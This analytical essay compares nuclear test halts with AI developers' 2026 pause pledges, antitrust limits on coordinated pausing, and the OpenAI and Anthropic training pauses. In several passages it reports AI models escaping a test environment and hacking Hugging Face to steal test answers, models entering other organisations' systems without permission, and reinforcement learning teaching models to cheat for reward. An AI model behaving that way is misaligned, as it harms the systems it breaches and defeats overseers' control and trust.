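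The earlier refusal looks similar. In 1986 the White House opposed any test moratorium without an overall agreement on nuclear arms, according to the Los Angeles Times. This suggests it saw a halt as a concession to make after arms reductions, when the country would depend less on its weapons. Reagan was ready to declare the Cold War over in the spring of 1988, but the United States kept testing for another four years. This continued testing is weaker evidence, because the Soviet Union had resumed its own tests by then, so there was no Soviet halt to join.

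Distrust played some part. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The director of the American arms control agency called the plan "largely propaganda", although Reagan himself welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, write that an agreement on medium-range missiles was all the Soviet side could salvage from the package. That was also the part on which the Americans had their own proposal.

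Gorbachev answered Bush's 1991 measures within eight days, but those measures took up proposals he had made years earlier (National Security Archive, 2016). He was therefore agreeing to something he already wanted, and the exchange could equally be read as Washington answering Moscow after several years.

Trust and need also affect each other. The United States wanted new warheads largely because it feared the Soviet Union, so whatever reduced that fear eventually reduced the demand for tests. The signals Kydd describes may have helped bring about the American halt of 1992 in this way, though they did not cause it directly. A developer's pause could have a similarly slow effect on a rival that fully believes the signal but still needs a better model to keep its customers.

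### What ten cases can show

Ten cases are very few for comparing five features of a gesture. The receiver's own reasons match all ten results only if "some" counts as yes, and it is easy to find reasons for a government to stop once we know that it did. If the two "some" entries were changed to "no", the match would fall to eight out of ten. A column filled in by tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. With five such columns, at least one would do so about a quarter of the time.

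The cases also aren't independent. Gorbachev made or shared in three of the gestures and received a fourth, so his personality and circumstances affect much of the table.

Famous gestures are also an unusual sample, because historians may never have noticed a government that quietly held back and got no response. This problem shows in Bowen's list of 29 Soviet attempts at reassurance, which was compiled from earlier research on signalling and general histories of the Cold War. Bowen counts 19 as successes, but 12 of those were agreements or summits, which required the other side to take part. Of the five unilateral troop cuts on the list, Bowen counts only the one in 1988 as a success. The list omits the test halts of 1958 and 1985, and it includes a successful halt in 1988, although the Soviet Union was still testing that year.

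It is also difficult to decide what counts as success. In three of the nine cases that Bowen examines closely, the list and the detailed chapters differ. The list counts the 1960 troop cut as a failure, for example, but Bowen concludes in the chapter on it that the Americans read it correctly. These differences may arise because a receiver can understand a signal without acting on it.

The two gestures that governments answered fastest came soon after events that had frightened both sides. Kennedy made his pledge eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and Bush made his a month after the attempted coup in Moscow. Either event might have led to some restraint without any gesture. If a developer paused just after a serious AI accident and its rivals then paused too, it would be similarly hard to tell whether the rivals were responding to the pause or to the accident.

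## What AI companies have promised about pausing, and what competition law lets them offer

An AI company that asks its competitors to pause may be breaking American competition law, whereas governments that stopped nuclear tests could openly ask their rivals to stop too. So far, AI companies have mostly issued statements about slowing down, and making them requires almost no sacrifice. A statement can still be informative if the company would be worse off for going back on it. Fearon called this "tying hands".

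### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's first promise

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that this was because none of them could trust the others to follow.

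But distrust may not have been the main obstacle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about safety by studying them. A developer that agreed would have kept training even if it had fully trusted its rivals.

In September 2023, Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, whatever its rivals were doing. It removed this commitment in February 2026. Kaplan told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The revised policy kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

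A pledge is a fairly weak commitment if the company can withdraw it by rewriting its own policy. Anthropic lost some goodwill among people who worry about AI when it dropped the pledge, but any commercial damage is hard to see. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that by late September, the company's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

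Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had publicly had to act on it, which is less damaging than breaking it. But rivals have learned that the pledge lasted less than two and a half years and that Anthropic gave it up because of competition. If Anthropic paused under the narrower promise, rivals could infer that it thought it was ahead, and some might speed up.

### The statements of June and July 2026

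In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The company argued that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a way to deliberate about AI. It wanted several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others. Anthropic wrote that if such checks existed and the others stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause".

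A racer could have made Anthropic's statement as easily as a conditional cooperator. Nobody can yet verify that a competitor has stopped training, so Anthropic was describing what it would do in circumstances unlikely to arise soon.

Employees of several companies published the next statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. They asked the American government to back international work on the tools and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki among the signatories, along with Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

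The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that many of them wanted only the option of pausing later. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the chief executives who signed "could just stop". The signatories had partly answered this in advance by conceding that no company or country would slow down alone.

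Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI risked little by signing, because their employers endorsed the statement. Zhao's signature is better evidence of personal conviction, because on the day the statement appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was attacking rival developers for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom". But Zhao does not decide alone whether Meta trains its next model.

The statement followed an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI had long pledged that if a model reached the level of risk its policy calls "critical", it would pause development until it could build better controls. Nolan reports that some outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. A rival can't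 tell whether a company has kept a promise if the company alone decides when the promise applies.

### Nine hours in September

On 12 September Amodei published a plan for slowing down, giving the Hugging Face incident and the growing use of AI to build AI as the reasons. It has three steps:

1. Developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
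3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would not slow anyone down. The second step would, but Amodei thought parts of it would need government help for legal reasons. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time and drew replies from other AI leaders the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and at 12.30 p.m. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said that the details needed working through.

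Gorbachev took eight days to answer Bush in 1991, but he promised to cut warheads, whereas Musk and Hassabis made no specific commitment. Altman went somewhat further and reportedly accepted the first step of the plan. He also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a share sale costs more than writing a post, but by the end of the month OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay had not left it short of money.

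Critics noticed that no one had given up much. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know the plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere, but expects him to revise his proposals whenever they get in Anthropic's way. Karpf's criticism is harder to answer, because more evidence of sincerity would not refute it.

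### The accord and the hotline

Governments responded later in September. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that, after a summit in Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. If the channel works, each government could use it to explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack, but it does not limit training on either side.

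On 29 September Trump and the leaders of the main American developers signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". The companies had already adopted or promised some of the accord's measures.

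The table gives a rough judgement of what it would cost to break each promise.

| Promise | How someone could break it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: pause at "critical" risk | Decide that no model has reached that level | Low, because OpenAI makes the decision |
| Anthropic, June: pause if others verifiably do | Keep training after rivals stop | Possibly high, but nobody can verify a stop yet |
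| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Oppose the tools it asks for | Anger among employees who signed |
| Anthropic, September: admit evaluators | Restrict what they see | Public complaints from the evaluators |
| Altman's reply | Refuse to admit evaluators | Embarrassment, and perhaps some resignations |
| Musk's and Hassabis's replies | They made no specific promise | None |
| White House accord | Avoid an audit or ignore its findings | The government's displeasure |
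| US–China channel | Conceal an incident | Loss of trust between the governments |

Breaking the accord may carry the heaviest penalty, even though the accord is voluntary. Over the summer the government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks under export controls, and had made OpenAI delay the full release of another. A company therefore has good reason to keep the president happy. But Trump promised on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle" AI, so he is unlikely to punish a company for training too fast. A company would therefore risk little by breaking its promises about pace, and much more by breaking those about audits and access.

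### Should anyone go first?

Anthropic argued in June that a developer that pauses alone gives up its lead to someone less careful. Amodei added in September that developers in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them.

Some people who share Anthropic's fears want it to declare a pause of about three months, move its researchers to safety work, let outsiders check that it has done so, and ask other developers to join. They expect this to put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have suggested that they would stop if others did. They also expect a pause to alarm governments more than any essay could. For instance, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, the head of Germany's information security agency called for a national AI safety institute. They doubt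 that anyone could gain much in three months.

If Amodei's estimates are right, a three-month pause could use up an American developer's entire lead over its nearest competitor, but only a quarter to a half of its lead over Chinese competitors. Geopolitical worries are therefore a weaker reason than commercial ones to refuse such a pause.

The two sides disagree about how likely rivals are to respond, and about how much harm a lost lead would do. Whether pausing first is better depends on both. In the rough figures from the LessWrong discussion, the chance of things going right was 80% if the careful developer built advanced AI first and 60% if someone else did. Suppose it would be 90% if everyone slowed down, and let *q* be the probability that the others respond to a pause. Pausing first is then better if 0.9*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.8, which requires *q* to be above two-thirds. But a developer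 that pauses for three months might catch up again. If pausing without a response would lower the chance only from 80% to 75%, *q* only needs to be above one-third.

Even one-third may be too high. In the nuclear cases, governments that held back had their own reasons, and nothing Musk or Altman wrote in September shows that they would hold back if it put them at a real disadvantage. Opponents also point out that a company can probably try this only once. If it pauses too early and nobody follows, its managers and investors will be less willing to try again when rivals are more frightened.

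A pause seems more likely to influence governments than to influence rivals directly. The Soviet and French halts in nuclear testing helped members of Congress who supported a test ban, and Congress could require a halt that the president would not offer. But six years passed between the House vote of 1986 and the American halt, and a three-month pause would end long before a similar campaign succeeded.

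It is also uncertain how investors would react to a pause. Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose seems to have helped its reputation and perhaps its sales, and supporters of a pause hope that pausing would do the same. But in that dispute Anthropic gave up one customer and kept improving its models, so it is weak evidence of how investors would react if the improvements stopped.

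### Promises with a trigger

A developer can avoid going first by making its pause depend on something else. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause related work.
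4. Researchers study the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once it meets agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme addresses one of the main doubts about voluntary pauses, that the developer chose a convenient moment, because a test result decides when the pause begins. The scheme also makes it safer to publish the kind of warning that can set off a chase in Ding's model, because rivals that hear it have to pause too. A racer could still avoid running a test that it expected its model to fail, or argue that its own work was unrelated to the danger.

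Another proposal, the internet forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, is aimed at researchers instead of companies. Each researcher would promise to stop work on making models more capable for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier developer signed the same promise. Until then, the organisers would keep the signatories' names secret and publish only the number of signatures from each company, without naming the companies.

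Signatories don't have to act until enough others have signed, so none of them can end up stopping alone. But the condition might never be met. The post suggests counting seven developers, five American and two Chinese. If each independently had a 70% chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven would reach it is about 8%. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise this to 17%.

A low chance of success also makes it easier for people to sign without meaning it. The pledge would be more informative as the totals approached *N*, because signatories would then expect to have to keep it. They could lose their jobs, and foreign employees on some American visas would have 60 days to find another sponsor. Employees willing to take that risk might also be willing to punish an employer that broke a promise of restraint, providing enforcement that company promises usually lack.

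### When a pause becomes an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output this way, and an agreement to stop developing products looks much like one.

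Section 1 does not stop a company from deciding by itself to pause, because it has not agreed to anything. Legal risk arises when its decision depends on what competitors do. Felstead examines the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme and finds that this risk varies with the strength of the commitment.

| Version | What holds developers to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Public pressure | Low |
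| Developers agree to pause together | Their agreement | High, perhaps illegal per se |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Lower, but still real |
| The law requires a pause | The state | Largely disappears |

Of the voluntary kinds of pause, a joint pause with terms, inspections and penalties for cheating would reassure rivals most, but it also carries the most legal risk. Each of those features makes the pause more credible and also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

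A good motive may not protect companies that agree to pause. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that the ban protected the public from dangerous buildings. The court rejected the defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a judge might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

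The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, can act against a company for an "invitation to collude" even if no competitor accepts it. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, one of two companies that printed most of the coupon booklets in American newspapers. Valassis's chief executive had told investors on a conference call that the company would stop undercutting its competitor, but would resume the price war if the competitor didn't follow. Valassis settled the case.

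An AI developer that said "we will extend our pause if OpenAI pauses, and resume if it doesn't" would be making an offer in much the same form. The FTC might well treat an offer about safety differently from one about coupon prices, but no company can count on that.

OpenAI could still lawfully pause after seeing Anthropic do so. American courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as proof of an agreement, because each may have watched the other and made its own decision. The clearest evidence that OpenAI was reciprocating would be a statement that it was pausing because Anthropic had, but a plaintiff's lawyer could try to use that statement as evidence of an agreement.

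### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers tested this reasoning by suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the proposal and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as the acceptance (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They also point to a working group of company representatives that had allegedly met regularly since July.

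The subscribers argue that they pay for a stream of improvements, so slower progress gives them less for the same money. They do not claim that prices rose, and they admit that any slowdown has not yet affected the products on sale. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the subscribers don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

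In early October the companies had not yet responded in court, and no judge had ruled on the claims. The court has scheduled a first case conference for 23 December.

The case looks weak on the public statements alone, for the same reason that they are weak signals. Musk's statement that "Dario is right", for example, does not commit him to anything. The working group could matter more, depending on what its members discussed. But even a weak case may change what companies say. The defendants can most simply answer that nobody promised to slow down, and a company that argues this in court will find it harder to persuade rivals that it intended to slow down.

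### A waiver or guidance

Amodei anticipated the legal difficulty and wrote that it would help if the government mediated discussions between developers, or at least issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to the Associated Press, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

They may both be right, because they seem to have had different steps in mind. A company can admit evaluators or publish its safety tests without agreeing on anything with its competitors, but it can't agree to limit the rate of progress without them. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of shared tests and standards, but less clearly true of a joint pause.

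The government has been suspicious of the request. On 15 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later called the companies' efforts "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep smaller competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some opponents of the large technology companies agree. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

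Most antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One worried that if officials could weigh safety against competition, they would soon weigh other political aims too. Several suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan the companies have described. This is a good time to seek guidance, because the department and the FTC are already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000.

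Guidance would help with federal enforcers, but customers and individual states could still sue. For example, a business review letter in August would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing in September. Felstead considers a law requiring pauses the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring, but does not expect Congress to pass one soon.

### What is left of the invitation

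The table applies Osgood's rules for GRIT to a developer in the United States. The risk assessments are judgements based on the cases above, and no court has ruled on statements like these.

| Osgood's rule | What the developer might announce | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the step | "We will stop pretraining for six weeks from 1 March." | Low |
| Carry it out on schedule | "We have now completed four of the six weeks." | Low |
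| Invite an answer | "We hope that other developers will consider doing the same." | Moderate |
| Keep the ability to retaliate | "We will resume if our competitors keep training." | High |
| Take larger steps if the other side answers | "We will stop for twelve weeks if our competitors stop for six." | High |

Any developer could make the legally safest announcements, including one that had planned to stop anyway. A conditional announcement would identify a developer that is willing to pause if its rivals do. In most of the ten historical cases, a gesture got a response if it came with a specific request that the other side could reasonably meet. However, a cautious lawyer would remove a specific request to competitors from an announcement.

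Competition law may also make sincere developers harder to recognise. In June, Anthropic wrote that it "expected" to pause if others did. It may have stopped short of a promise because it was unwilling to make one or because its lawyers wouldn't allow it, and rivals can't tell which. If the law leads developers who would pause to be vague, they will sound like developers who are vague because they don't intend to stop.

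A developer could promise to resume only when a condition unrelated to its competitors' behaviour is met, such as outside evaluators being satisfied with its safeguards. This would show that it was serious about safety, but not that it would match a rival's restraint. It could also make its offer to the government by supporting a law that would limit every developer equally. American law gives companies wide freedom to lobby for rules, even ones that would reduce competition. Rivals would hear the offer too, but they would know the company might never have to keep it.

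Antitrust law keeps companies from inviting their rivals to pause, but it would not stop the American government from proposing matching pauses to China. Trump was asked to do much less than that at the September summit, and said afterwards that he had not wanted to do anything, "because we're leading".

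## The training pauses of 2026 and how rivals responded

While AI companies were discussing how they might slow down together, two of them stopped some of their own training. OpenAI paused in August 2026 and again in September. Anthropic disclosed a pause at the start of September and announced a longer one on 30 November. The first three pauses followed incidents in which models from several developers went online or entered other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic said no incident prompted the fourth.

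| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | To strengthen security and monitoring |
| Anthropic, disclosed in early September | Some training of unreleased models | The rest of its training | "Several weeks" | Two incidents reported in late July |
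| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use of its most powerful models | Product launches | 11 days | A further incident |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

As of early December, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the main Chinese developers had not publicly matched any of these pauses.

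### Models held back from release

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. This was a release hold, not a training pause. Anthropic kept developing its Mythos models and released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Rivals could see from the April decision that Anthropic would give up some sales to prevent misuse, but they learned little about whether it would slow its research.

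OpenAI held back a model called Astra in August. After a few days of tests, the company concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 7 August 2026). "Critical" is the highest risk level in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

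A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about Astra's delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But the government forced both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back other models that summer. A company that expects to be ordered to delay a model may prefer to act first and take the credit, so even a company intent on racing might have delayed Astra.

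Amodei disclosed two more restrictions in his November essay. Anthropic had stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and it had limited internal use of one frontier model until it could run more tests. The second restriction should interest rivals more, because it may also slow Anthropic's research.

Developers also postpone models because the results are disappointing or the equipment is late. Rivals learn nothing about a developer's intentions from such delays. Neither company gave such a reason for any of the four training pauses, although part of OpenAI's August pause resembled an infrastructure delay.

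### OpenAI's two weeks in August

OpenAI gave its fullest account of its pauses on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately to decide whether that work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

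OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The company was using smaller runs to test its safeguards and look for evidence that its models behaved as intended. It said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Much of the work on Astra also remained paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, starting with safety research. A sceptical rival could call this an infrastructure delay, because the work was on hold until engineers finished an upgrade, and OpenAI presumably wanted to restart it as soon as they did.

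OpenAI has given several reasons for the August pause. In its statement, the company cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and that the company had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development once a model reached the critical level. In September Emmanuel Marill, who runs OpenAI in Europe, told a German newspaper that the company had stopped training Astra for two weeks because it saw that the model's alignment was not perfect (APA's *Training von OpenAI-Modell aus Sicherheitsgründen gestoppt* (2026)).

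These reasons could all be true, but they suggest different things about OpenAI's future behaviour. A company that pauses because its policy requires it should pause again at the next threshold. One that pauses when it notices bad behaviour in a model might pause more often, and one that was only repairing its security has no reason to pause again once the repairs are done. Rivals who want to predict OpenAI's next move don't know which of these descriptions fits it.

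OpenAI's decision to apply its own rule early is better evidence of its intentions than the two-week pause that followed. OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached the critical level, its evidence in August was preliminary, and Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. A developer intent on racing could have ordered more tests and kept training while it waited for the results. The pause itself is less informative because such a developer might also keep a published promise to avoid embarrassment. However, OpenAI was also announcing that it had an unusually powerful model, which could help its reputation among customers and investors.

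According to Marill, OpenAI paused before it told the public. That counts against the suspicion that the pause was for show, although the company may always have meant to publicise it later. Because OpenAI described the two-week pause only after it had ended, rivals had no chance to respond while it was under way.

### Did Anthropic follow OpenAI?

Two weeks after that statement, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. Like OpenAI, it halted reinforcement learning.

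The dates make it unlikely that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI's August statement about its own pause. If "several weeks" means at least three, the pause Anthropic disclosed in the week of 31 August had begun by about 10 August, eight days before that statement. Anthropic might still have been reacting to OpenAI's notice of 7 August, which mentioned pausing some internal work on Astra, or to something its staff had heard privately.

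The incidents are a simpler explanation. Both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to get its reward by cheating. Both built systems that monitor a model and can halt it, and both asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review the incidents. Since both had the same fault in the same part of their work, they would probably have stopped that part whether or not they were watching each other. Anthropic had also been moving about 150 product engineers to security since April.

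Meta's case complicates this explanation a little. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed an incident of its own in early August. Yet Nolan describes Anthropic as only the second leading developer to reveal a training pause, so Meta had not revealed one by 2 September. Evidently, an incident did not lead every developer to pause training, or at least to disclose a pause. But Meta attributed its incident to a mistake by an outside testing company, and may have seen nothing in its own training that needed fixing.

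Others credited the employees' statement of 28 July. Roon, a commentator widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote "Pacing the frontier success story?" and added that next time the companies should act before losing control of their models. The statement may have made it easier for managers to approve a pause, but its signatories had not asked for an immediate slowdown.

OpenAI's example probably influenced Anthropic's decision to talk about its pause more than its decision to pause. Once OpenAI had described its own pause in public and won some praise for it, Anthropic had little reason to keep quiet. Nolan suggests that by then each company was trying to look more attentive to safety than the other, without slowing down so much that customers left. Both were also reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of about a trillion dollars. Such competition can produce real restraint,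 but a company that takes part is responding to its audience and may not have changed its mind about whether its rival can be trusted.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that develops AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down". His objection fits the models of gradual restraint, which depend on each side knowing in advance what the other will do and being able to check that it did. Neither company had announced its pause beforehand or said what a rival could do to prolong it.

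### OpenAI's 11 days in September

On 11 September news emerged that Altman had told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers (Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026)). OpenAI did pause nine days later, but it did so to secure its systems after its models were involved in another incident.

This was the broadest of the four pauses. OpenAI suspended all training, testing and tool use of its most powerful models and at first gave no date for resuming, according to *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026) from Le Recul, a French website that fact-checks AI companies' claims. The pause was OpenAI's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

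The public heard about the pause late, both when it began and when it ended.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 September | The pause begins |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces it |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches a new model |
| 1 October | Training resumes, after 11 days |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces that it has resumed |

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the dates on which training stopped and restarted. The 23 October announcement covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company said it had now barred internet access during frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

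A rival that relied on OpenAI's announcements would have believed for about three weeks in October that the company was still pausing training. If Anthropic had decided on 25 September to stop training for as long as OpenAI did, it would have paused alone from 1 to 23 October. Its managers would have felt cheated when they found out, even if OpenAI had not meant to mislead anyone. A developer that wants rivals to respond to its pause has to announce the end as promptly as the beginning.

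Le Recul points out that OpenAI launched a new model on 29 September, four days after announcing the pause. The model was rated "critical" for cybersecurity, the level that had led OpenAI to withhold Astra in August. The launch is consistent with the pause, because OpenAI had stopped training over weaknesses in its research systems and could sell a finished model without using them. But the launch makes the pause look like a smaller sacrifice, since OpenAI gave up some research time and kept releasing new products.

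OpenAI's rivals kept launching models too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google kept updating Gemini. Launches are poor evidence of how fast a company is training, because most of the training happened earlier. But OpenAI had not asked its rivals to slow down, and none said it was doing so in response to OpenAI's slowdown.

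OpenAI later said that it had paused in September "at a real competitive cost". That may well be true, but the pause lasted only 11 days, and nearly any developer would want to find out how its models had got past its security before training more powerful ones.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei said the November delay was different. In the paragraph of the essay that StanislavKrym quoted on LessWrong, he wrote that Anthropic had delayed "proactively" after deciding that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. He called six weeks "very substantial", given how close together the leading American companies are.

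Rojas reports that, alongside the delay, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security and monitoring. It had already moved dozens of others indefinitely. Smaller-scale research would continue, and Amodei expected it to make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay".

The transfers give rivals better evidence than the delay alone that the pause was deliberate. If Anthropic had been waiting for chips, or had reached a natural gap between pretraining runs, its pretraining staff might have had time to spare. But it would have had no reason to take people away from reinforcement learning and inference, which a gap in pretraining does not interrupt. However, outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the transfers, and the company can move people back.

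Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. In the same essay, Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of at least 60 days.

Rivals may find a 14-day pause unconvincing, since Quek's respondents were unimpressed by small payments and Amodei has publicly said he thinks the full pause should be 60 days. But a conditional cooperator would also choose a short pause on its own, to avoid falling too far behind rivals that kept racing, and accept a long one if everyone had to observe it. A developer intent on racing could make the same two proposals in the hope of holding back its competitors, so the gap between 14 and 60 days doesn't help rivals tell the two apart.

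Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Because this condition concerns only Anthropic's own work, a rival that stopped training in December would have no assurance that Anthropic would hold back for longer in return. This makes the delay incomplete as a conditional offer, although competition law gave Anthropic a good reason not to give that assurance.

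### What Amodei expects rivals to do

The essay describes a different way for one company's restraint to spread, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals adopt it because they want the same employees and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so.

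If this works, rivals only have to notice that they are losing people, whether or not they trust Anthropic or believe it is sincere. It could draw in a developer intent on racing as easily as one willing to cooperate if others do, which is an advantage over every mechanism that depends on reassurance.

Rivals will copy a practice only if it doesn't set them back much. A company that copies Anthropic's embedded evaluators gives up some privacy but doesn't fall behind, while one that copies a six-week delay loses six weeks to any competitor that doesn't. Pressure from a few disappointed job candidates would have to be very strong to outweigh that loss, though it might be enough to get companies to copy the 14-day wait.

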